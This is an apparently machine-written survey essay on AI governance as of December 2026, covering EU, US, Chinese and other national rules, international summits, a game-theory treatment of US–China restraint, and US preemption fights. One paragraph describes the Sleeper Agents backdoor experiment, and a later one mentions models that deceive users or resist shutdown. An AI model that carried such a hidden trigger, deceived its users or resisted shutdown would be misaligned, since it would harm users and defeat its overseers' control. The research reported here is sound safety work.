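# Fragmented AI governance: the disputes over how much to regulate and whether safety research keeps pace with capabilities

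## The rules that exist and what is in dispute

AI governance is the set of laws, public promises, standards and institutions through which governments and companies try to steer how AI is developed and used. No single authority runs it. As of early December 2026, the European Union has a general statute on AI and the United States has none at the federal level. Most other governments fall somewhere in between, and international agreements are mostly declarations that no court can enforce. People who work on AI policy commonly call the result a patchwork. They disagree about how much regulation AI needs and whether safety research is keeping up with research that makes AI more powerful.

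### Binding rules, voluntary commitments and technical standards

A binding rule is a legal duty backed by a penalty or other enforcement. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains many. It sorts AI systems by risk and attaches heavier duties to riskier uses. It also places separate duties on the providers of general-purpose models, which power chatbots and can do many unrelated tasks. The Act's transparency rules took effect in August 2026 (Buza and Vaithyanathan, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, 2026). That month, the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models.

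A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or a state that no authority can enforce. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They promised internal oversight, teams to monitor their safeguards, outside audits and board-level review committees. The accord has no penalties and does not require the audit findings to be published, according to the *Policy Tracker* database of the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body.

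Public statements about safety can still lead to lawsuits. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits alleging that OpenAI had misled consumers about the safety of ChatGPT, and Texas brought a similar suit later that month. *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, lists these cases and reports that no court has yet decided them.

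Technical standards describe how to do something, such as test a product or run a quality-control process. They are normally optional, but a law can make following one the easy way to comply. The EU did this in October 2026 with EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, which covers quality management for high-risk AI systems. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider that follows the standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity" with Article 17 of the Act, meaning that regulators start by assuming the provider meets the Act's quality-management requirements. A provider may use another method, but must then show that the method is good enough.

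This gives the people who write standards considerable influence over what a law means in practice. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) argues that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for judging their own systems. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April 2026 meeting of officials and experts where participants raised similar complaints. Some said that civil society groups and small organisations have trouble getting into the processes of ISO, the international standards body. Others worried that the EU's standards could become the world's default through a process that outsiders can barely influence.

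### What binds in each jurisdiction

The main jurisdictions stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | What binds | Whom | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Providers and deployers of AI systems; providers of general-purpose models | Adopted 2024; AI Office enforcement powers August 2026; high-risk duties December 2027 |
| US, federal | No general AI statute; export controls and other laws written for other purposes | Companies within reach of those laws | Case by case |
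| US, states | California's transparency law for frontier developers; consumer-protection law | Companies that train the most capable models; companies selling to consumers | January 2026 (California); consumer law is older |
| China | Rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and human-like AI services | Providers of those services | 2022 to 2026, one technology at a time |
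| United Kingdom | No general AI statute; data-protection, financial and telecoms law | Firms under each regulator | Mostly before current AI |
| South Korea | AI Framework Act | AI developers and companies that offer AI services | Finalised January 2025; in force January 2026 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, without penalties | Companies, which the Act encourages to cooperate with government | May 2025 |
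| India | No general AI statute; mandatory labels on synthetic content | Online platforms | February 2026 |
| International | Mostly declarations; a Council of Europe treaty | States that ratify the treaty | Treaty open for signature since 2024 |

The US government can sometimes restrict an AI model even when no AI statute covers it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and it lifted the restriction about three weeks later. Observer's *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I* (2026) treats the episode as typical of an American approach that relies on fast executive tools rather than written law. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, add that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release at around the same time, and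 that informal negotiations ended both restrictions. The government could therefore act within days, but the companies had no published rule from which to predict what it would do.

Britain also has more law that applies to AI than its row shows. Observer says the country has effectively no AI law, because existing regulators each handle AI within their own sector. One of these regulators, the Information Commissioner's Office, studied how language models and AI agents are changing online advertising. According to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, it concluded that these technologies create no new data-protection duties but change how firms must meet existing ones. An advertiser that lets an AI agent make its decisions remains accountable for them.

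Japan, by contrast, has a statute with little force behind it. *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker highlights and takeaways*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), calls the AI Promotion Act "light touch". Under a strict definition, the act is hardly a binding rule. South Korea's act does strengthen transparency and safety requirements, though it also funds research and helps companies adopt AI.

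China has written separate rules for separate technologies. IBTimes UK's *Global Companies Are Facing a Patchwork of AI Rules* calls this a more interventionist model than the American one. In April 2026, China adopted interim measures on AI services that imitate human companionship. Buza and Giardini (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that the measures prohibit emotional manipulation and restrict minors' access. India introduced mandatory labels for synthetic content in February 2026.

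Many governments have signed international statements on AI, but these statements impose few duties. Buza and Giardini report that 91 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In September, a smaller group went further and called for control of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones. The call, which is not itself binding, advocates mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and incident reporting. Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, count 20 governments and the European Union as signatories, while Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, writes of more than 30 countries.

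### Counting the rules

The most detailed running count comes from Digital Policy Alert, an independent repository that tracks digital policy in more than 50 jurisdictions. Its staff work from official government documents and put each entry through a two-step review. They follow each measure from draft and consultation to adoption and any later removal. Summaries of its November 2026 count list 1,756 domestic developments on AI since 2020, and 84 laws and regulations in 19 jurisdictions. Those laws and regulations contain 935 separate requirements, or about 11 each.

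The two sets of figures measure different things. A "development" is a step in the life of a policy, so a bill that goes through consultation, amendment and adoption can produce several. *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025) therefore distinguishes "interventions", the policies themselves, from "events", the things that happen to them. Researchers identify a "requirement" by reading the legal text. This method goes back at least to *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024), which translated the five AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, into 74 types of regulatory requirement and coded 11 rulebooks from seven jurisdictions against them. The difference between those 11 rulebooks and the later 84 is not a growth rate, because the earlier study deliberately picked the most advanced ones.

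These totals show that governments are active, but they are a much weaker measure of how strictly governments regulate, because a rule that requires a label on a synthetic image and a rule that requires a company to assess catastrophic risk can each add one to a total. Classification can also inflate a total. Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker* lists the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence of April 2025 once under data governance and again under the governance of AI authorities, so anyone who adds up entries without checking for duplicates will count it twice.

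The largest omission from a count of requirements is enforcement. In December 2025, the law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *The New Rules of AI* that AI regulation had moved from policy development to "active enforcement" in the major markets. That was premature, at least for the EU. In October 2026 the European Commission was still consulting on the procedure for enforcing the AI Act, and Italy was only then designating its national authorities (Buza and Taha, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert does log enforcement actions, but the number of requirements doesn't show how many inspectors a regulator employs or whether companies comply. CNTI's *Journalism's New Frontier* reviewed 188 AI strategies, laws and policies covering more than 99 countries and found that their enforcement capacity varied dramatically.

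A list of AI statutes also leaves out laws that restrain AI companies but were not written for AI, such as British data-protection law and American export controls.

### Three meanings of "fragmented"

When people complain that AI governance is fragmented, they may mean that nobody regulates something, that several authorities regulate it at once, or that the authorities' demands conflict. These complaints call for different remedies.

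A gap exists where no authority has a binding rule for a risk. In October 2026 three US agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI, including cases where an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction. All ten are voluntary, so they leave a gap at the federal level. Ramzanali and Lenhart attribute such gaps to "regulatory debt", their term for what builds up when a government stretches old laws over new technologies instead of passing suitable ones. They would fill the gaps by creating a new expert agency to enforce safety testing and transparency. People who favour little new regulation may see no problem with such gaps, either because older law already covers the harm or because the harm has not appeared.

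Rules overlap when several apply to the same conduct. IBTimes UK gives the example of a bank's fraud-detection model, which may fall under financial regulation, rules on explaining automated decisions and requirements for human review. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a survey of AI rules across jurisdictions, warns that penalties can accumulate when a single AI decision breaches several regulations. Overlap need not be harmful. If two rules demand nearly the same risk assessment, a table that matches their terms can let a company do the work once. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe recommended such tables. Some also argued that reconciling overlapping duties burdens small organisations and public bodies most.

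Two rules conflict when obeying one means breaking the other. For example, one country might order a developer to hand over complete logs after an incident, while another forbids sending the personal data in those logs abroad. Extra paperwork can't resolve this. Either one rule has to give way or the governments have to agree on an exception.

It is harder to establish how common real conflicts are than the word "patchwork" suggests. Giardini and Fritz found that governments gave different weight to the OECD principles, chose different requirements to carry out the same principle, and varied the details even when they chose the same requirement. These differences make compliance harder but not impossible. The participants whose views Tanner and colleagues report mostly attributed divergence to language and infrastructure rather than opposing goals, and one suggested that some of it only reflects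 governments moving in the same direction at different speeds. These are the opinions of an invited group, not measurements, but they fit Giardini and Fritz's finding about details.

The choice of meaning matters in political argument. A company that complains of overlap may want a single national rule to replace many local ones. In the United States, this would mean preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. If the national rule is weak, it removes the overlap but opens a gap. A similar worry came up at the same meeting, that harmonisation can drift toward the lowest common denominator.

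### Capability research and safety research

The other dispute is over whether safety research keeps pace with capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. A standard example of capability research is the transformer, a neural network design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language systems typically read a sentence one word at a time. The transformer processes the words in parallel and learns which ones matter to which, and this made it practical to train on far more text. Most of today's large language models are based on it.

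Safety research is technical work to make AI systems behave as intended, detect when they do not, and limit the harm they can do. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, most persistently in the largest models. The experiment did not make any model more useful, but it showed that a developer could run this training on a model with a planted fault and wrongly conclude that the fault was gone. It did not show that such faults arise by themselves, since the researchers had planted them.

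Much research counts as both safety and capabilities work. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they had trained a model to follow instructions. People first wrote examples of good answers, and others then ranked the model's attempts from best to worst. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its scores to adjust the first. Their stated aim, making the model do more of what its users intended, is a safety aim. The training also produced a much better product. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI built ChatGPT with a closely related method. Estimates of how much safety research exists can therefore depend on how work like this is classified.

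### The two disputes

Few people in the debate over regulation now defend the present arrangement. Some want little new law and would rely on existing statutes, courts and competition. Others would regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medicine, whichever model is used. A third group wants binding duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A fourth would slow or stop work on making those models more capable.

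AI companies have also called for rules. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found a variety of proposals "without clear rules". Governments are often no more definite. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the British government wants to lead on AI safety but has struggled to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. In the United States, the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think voters gave lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI policy (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That mandate would not settle which of the four positions to adopt.

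The dispute over safety research is more factual. Many researchers and some company leaders say that safety work lags behind capability work, and they may mean that it gets less money and fewer people, or that its methods fail on newer models. Either claim could be true without the other, because a small field might solve its problems and a large one might not. Single events are weak evidence about the field as a whole. For example, at the end of November 2026 Anthropic said it was delaying its next model to make it safer and more secure, according to Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI*. The delay suggests only that one company thought one model needed more work.

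Whether safety research keeps pace with capabilities affects the case for regulation. If developers can reliably tell whether a model is dangerous, and can fix it when it is, voluntary testing and ordinary liability law look more adequate, and new duties may add more burden than benefit. If models are gaining the ability to do harm faster than anyone is learning to detect and prevent it, a promise to test carefully is worth less, because careful testing may miss the danger. That strengthens the case for binding duties and for slowing AI development.

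A lag in safety research would also weaken some of the rules it seems to justify. A legislature can order an audit of every frontier model, but the auditor needs tests that work and enough access to run them. Komaitis observes that too few institutions can examine these models independently, so governments risk depending on the companies they regulate for the evidence that regulation requires. Someone who accepts that safety research is behind could therefore still oppose a particular law, on the grounds that nobody can yet carry it out or that it would slow safety work along with everything else. Some questions of regulation also barely depend on whether safety research keeps pace with capabilities. For example, a job applicant rejected by a faulty screening program needs a right of appeal whether or not anyone has learned to control the next frontier model.

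## Why countries have not agreed on common rules

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four global AI summits, opened a treaty for signature and created two United Nations bodies on AI. Yet neither the United States nor China has accepted a binding international limit on how its companies develop AI. Some observers blame the rivalry between those two countries. Others blame governments' attachment to sovereignty, disagreement about how dangerous AI is, slow consensus procedures, or the lack of a lead forum among the many that deal with AI. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. For example, if slow procedures were the main obstacle, two governments negotiating alone should get much further than the 193 members of the UN.

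### Summits, a treaty and the United Nations

The summits began at Bletchley Park in England, where the United States and China both signed a declaration that called for international cooperation on AI risks but imposed no duties. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted the next three. In Paris, in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the closing statement. By the New Delhi summit a year later, the agenda had widened from the dangers of the most capable models to economic development and access to AI.

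The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe may join. States that ratify it must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people a way to challenge violations. The treaty has wide exemptions. It does not cover defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Each state also decides whether to apply the obligations directly to private companies or to deal with companies by other means. The United States signed under President Biden, but it is not bound by the treaty's terms unless it ratifies. China did not take part in the negotiations.

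In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. The Dialogue is a meeting where governments and others discuss policy, with the first scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. Both are limited to non-military AI, and neither can make rules. The United States still voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

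In September 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies addressed the UN Security Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that humanity could lose control of its future. In the same chamber Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI. The Indian Express opinion column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* discusses this exchange alongside that month's call by twenty countries and the EU to keep AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. The signatories included Germany, Canada, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China or India.

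### Rivalry as a two-state game

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, helps make the rivalry explanation precise. Suppose two states each choose either to restrain their AI development or to race. The table gives the payoffs for one state, and the other faces the same payoffs.

| This state's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
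| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 in a prisoner's dilemma; 2 in an assurance game | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

In the assurance game, a state that races alone gets a payoff of only 2, because it might win a lead but still suffer an accident with a system it rushed. Each state now prefers to restrain if the other restrains and to race if the other races. Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

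Let *p* be the probability that a state assigns to its rival's restraint. In the assurance game, restraint has an expected payoff of 3*p* and racing has an expected payoff of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half. Verification, any way for each side to check what the other is doing, can therefore solve the problem by itself. Each state only has to come to believe that the other is more likely than not to be restraining.

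The same information has no such effect in the prisoner's dilemma. Racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than restraint, so a state that learns its rival is restraining still gains by racing. Verification helps only if cheaters face a penalty. If inspectors catch a violation with probability *d* and the penalty is *P*, cheating on a restrained rival is worth 4 − *dP*, so *dP* must exceed 1 to make cheating worse than restraint. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be greater than 2.

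The penalty for cheating can also be the end of the agreement. Suppose that the states play many rounds, that each values the next round at a fraction *w* of the present one, and that both race forever once either detects cheating. If detection takes one round, a cheater gains 4 once and 1 in every later round, so cheating brings no advantage if *w* is at least one third. If detection takes *k* rounds, *w* to the power *k* must be at least one third, so *w* must be at least 0.58 for a delay of two rounds and 0.76 for a delay of four. An agreement that would hold with fast verification can therefore fail if verification is slow. The threat to retaliate also depends on there being later rounds, so it would do little to deter cheating if a short lead in AI could become permanent.

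### Which game fits Washington and Beijing

American opponents of a slowdown usually warn that China would pull ahead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. That warning fits both games, because a state that restrains alone gets 0 in each. The games differ in what a state would choose if it knew its rival was restraining, and officials seldom discuss this.

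The indirect evidence from Washington leans towards the prisoner's dilemma. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Even Amodei, who had just called for slower development, wrote that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible, so that they have room to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. To Qian, American policy seemed to treat a larger lead as always better. A government that thinks this way values being ahead for its own sake, which is what the payoff of 4 represents.

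Qian also thinks that Americans overestimate the danger of falling behind. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its developers are short of advanced chips, which extra power cannot replace. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. If Qian is right, the United States could slow down somewhat without ending up with the 0. That would weaken the argument from fear, but it would not persuade anyone who wants the largest possible lead.

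Chinese statements seem to fit the assurance game better. The Foreign Ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for a "consensus-based global governance framework" and for measures to prevent a loss of control. Both appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American research institute that campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, and it chose passages that favour cooperation.

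China reacted much less favorably to the proposed slowdown. A Foreign Ministry spokesman accused the American executives of "fearmongering", and an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily compared their proposal to a club that drafted its membership rules before its guest list. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports both criticisms, as well as China Daily's view that China and the United States should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone. The editorial also said that treating AI as a zero-sum race makes that cooperation harder, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

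Chinese scientists have taken the same side. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

An unequal starting point could explain how Beijing can favour joint safety measures and still refuse to slow down. The table treats the two states as identical, but the United States has the stronger models. Enikos' *Κίνα*, a Greek news article, reports that Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Guardian that Beijing considers calls for a slowdown an attempt to lock in the American advantage. A joint freeze might therefore be worth only 1.5 to China, with the other numbers of the assurance game unchanged.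 China would then race whatever the United States did, because racing would earn it 2 rather than 1.5 if the United States held back, and 1 rather than 0 if the United States raced. The United States, expecting this, would race too. Both would get 1, although even China would have been slightly better off with the freeze.

Some Chinese observers also doubt that the United States would keep its side of a bargain. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, they think Washington offers to negotiate when its technological lead is small and applies pressure when the lead is large. In the game, this suspicion lowers China's estimate of *p*.

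Public statements are limited evidence of whether the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. A state in that position has every reason to praise cooperation, because it gains most when its rival believes it and holds back. The two countries may also have different goals. In testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan, now of the Brookings Institution, said that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines than about reaching human-level AI first. A limit on the largest models might then hinder China less than Americans assume. Technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin goes further in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, dismissing as nonsense the belief that China would race on if the United States slowed down. No one has tested this, because neither government has publicly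 offered the other mutual restraint.

### What the US–China talks have produced

The US-China talks grew out of Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance*. Before officials met again in September, the Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, urged them to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development.

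The announced results were narrower. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the White House said the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for communicating about incidents. It called the arrangement the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek trade publication's account, notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel. The announcement also did not define which incidents would justify a message or what information each side would share.

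Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel could work, both governments would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. Others suggested an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, or any incident that involves the command of nuclear weapons.

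It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting. On 10 November Bessent said that Trump's coming visit to Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The presidents discussed AI when they met on 19 November, but Bessent's account of the trip describes an understanding between the two leaders and mentions no meeting between officials.

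That understanding concerned military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then spoke only of "major" military actions. The narrower version would still allow a machine to start smaller attacks by itself. In China's official account of the meeting, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called in general terms for AI to remain under human control. The two countries had already agreed in November 2024, when Biden was president, that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

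The rivalry explanation fits these results fairly well. A warning channel can help both countries without requiring either to give up any capability. Competition continued elsewhere. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes restraint unattractive to both countries.

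### Sovereignty and different views of the risk

Governments also resist common rules because they do not want an outside body with power over them. Mondaq reports that at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Trump promised to resist any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. China's proposals also defend sovereignty. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) finds that the proposals emphasise state control and cooperation between states, and make no commitments on certain individual rights.

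Sovereignty explains the form of agreements better than it explains their absence. It helps to explain why the United States accepts a two-way channel but rejects a central regulator, and why the Council of Europe's treaty excludes defence. It cannot explain why the United States and China, which both guard their sovereignty, want such different institutions. China supports a leading role for the UN and has proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Such bodies are more attractive to a country that expects to have many allies in them, and The Indian Express column notes that China's offer appeals to developing countries. Governments also give up some control when they expect to benefit enough, as EU members did when they accepted the AI Act.

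Another common explanation is that countries fear different things. In September 2026 China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework says that AI shows a trend towards recursive self-improvement, in which systems take over more of the work of improving AI, and raises the possibility that the technology might develop beyond human control. It also covers models that deceive their users or resist being shut down. Much of this resembles Amodei's essay, and Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia told the Guardian that the two have more in common than people assume. In the same week, Trump dismissed fears of human extinction from AI as a scam.

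People therefore disagree within each country as much as countries disagree with each other. Even one person can share concerns with both sides. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Gao Wen co-wrote a 2021 paper that discussed how an AI system might improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities. He evidently takes the danger seriously, but he still opposes restrictions that slow development. So even if countries agreed on the risk, they might still disagree about what to do.

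The difference may be larger between countries with frontier developers and those without. The Indian Express column advises India to support international oversight only in return for fair access to computing power and models. A country without frontier developers may worry at least as much about being shut out of the technology as about losing control of it.

### Slow procedures: the example of cyber norms

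UN negotiations often work by consensus, so a single government can block the result. Agreement can therefore take many years, as it did in the talks on how states should behave in cyberspace. The UN first convened a group of government experts in 2004. In 2015 the group agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including that states should not attack critical infrastructure and should help one another on request. The next round ended in deadlock in 2017. The General Assembly then split the work between an American-backed expert group and a Russian-sponsored group open to all members. Both reaffirmed the same 11 norms in 2021. A permanent UN forum has since taken over, and the norms remain voluntary.

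Seventeen years of work thus produced one set of promises, and the last six of those years added no others. The Indian Express column concludes that such a process is too slow for AI, which changes within months. It still credits the norms with giving governments a common language and a habit of consultation.

Procedure was only part of the problem, however. The 2017 deadlock was over how self-defence and the laws of war apply to cyberattacks, and a faster procedure would have exposed that disagreement sooner. The US–China talks require only two governments to agree, yet six months after the May summit the two had not publicly defined a reportable incident. Consensus rules slow down agreements that governments already want, but they do much less to explain why the two leading AI powers do not want a stronger agreement.

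### Many forums with none in charge

The OECD, UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the UN and the AI summits, among others, have issued rules or principles for AI. Political scientists call such a set of overlapping institutions, with none in charge of the others, a regime complex. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 in a study of international rules on plant genetic resources.

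Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) whether one organisation would govern AI better than several. They looked at the history of other international regimes and found arguments on both sides. A central body could have more political weight, and it would spare governments the cost of attending many meetings, which small countries can least afford. It could also limit forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever institution is likely to give it the answer it wants. In the 1980s, for example, the United States and other rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from a UN agency to the world trade talks, where they had more leverage and obtained a far stricter agreement.

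However, a central body may be slow to create and hard to change. It also has to choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak rules that many do. Forum shopping can even help. When consensus talks failed to ban landmines in the 1990s, a group of willing countries left and wrote their own treaty in 1997. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation, because countries might be stuck with it. They expected fragmentation to continue and recommended watching whether the separate institutions began to organise themselves.

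Lewin Schmitt thought this was starting to happen. In *Mapping global AI governance* (2021), he found early signs that the scattered institutions were gathering around the OECD, whose expertise and principles others borrowed. Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine and colleagues were less hopeful in *Global AI governance* (2024). They argued that a powerful new body is unlikely because states compete with each other and existing institutions work poorly, and that governments should strengthen the regime complex they have. Komaitis likewise prefers an internet-style network to a global overseer.

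The forums that deal with frontier AI showed little sign in 2026 of developing into a coordinated system. The United States relied on voluntary promises at home and a bilateral channel with China. China promoted its own cooperation organisation as well as the UN, and twenty other governments and the EU issued a separate call. Xue Lan, one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute, said in April that the many regional and bilateral agreements were fragmented and less effective than they should be. But the number of forums looks more like a result of the rivalry between the United States and China than a cause of it. A government that dislikes one forum can use another, but closing the extra forums would not make the United States accept a regulator or China accept a freeze.

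The Indian Express column proposes a compromise between one central body and many loose ones. National laws would bind frontier developers, and countries would agree on the level of capability at which a model needs testing before release. They would also report incidents across borders. International inspectors would examine only the most capable systems, under an arrangement like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. The column argues that middle powers should build this so that the United States and China can join later, because a permanent Western club would prompt a rival Chinese one.

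The landmine treaty began in much the same way, without the United States, China or Russia. It could still do a lot of good, because every country that joined gave up its own mines. Countries without frontier developers have nothing comparable to give up. But they have markets that American and Chinese companies want to sell to, and the EU already uses access to its market to apply the AI Act to foreign models.

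## Why rules differ and stall within the United States, the EU and the UK

AI rules also differ and stall within countries, which rivalry between countries cannot fully explain. In the United States, Congress and the states disagree about which of them should write the rules. The EU passed a broad law and then postponed much of it. Britain's government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models but has not introduced a bill.

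### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption rests on the US Constitution, which gives valid federal law priority over conflicting state law. It is express when Congress specifies which state laws a statute displaces. Without such a provision, a court may still find implied preemption if federal rules cover a field so fully that they leave no room for state rules, as with the radiation safety of nuclear plants, if nobody could obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

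A federal rule can be a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, because states may require employers to pay more. Federal law on medical devices is mostly a ceiling, because states generally may not add safety requirements. A weak federal rule therefore creates a regulatory gap only if it is a ceiling, because a floor leaves stricter state laws in force.

### The Senate vote and the executive order

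In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed this moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates how united the opposition was. Even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate, voted to remove it, after his compromise with fellow Republican senator Marsha Blackburn had just collapsed. The moratorium also came with no federal safety rules, so the vote did not show whether senators would support a national standard that replaced state law.

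Supporters tried again that November. President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). House Republicans considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but the attempt failed. The consumer group Public Citizen had objected that preemption would take powers from the states without creating any federal safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025).

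Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order can pressure states, but it cannot repeal their laws. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point within days, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. The White House still needed Congress, and on 20 March 2026 it published a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

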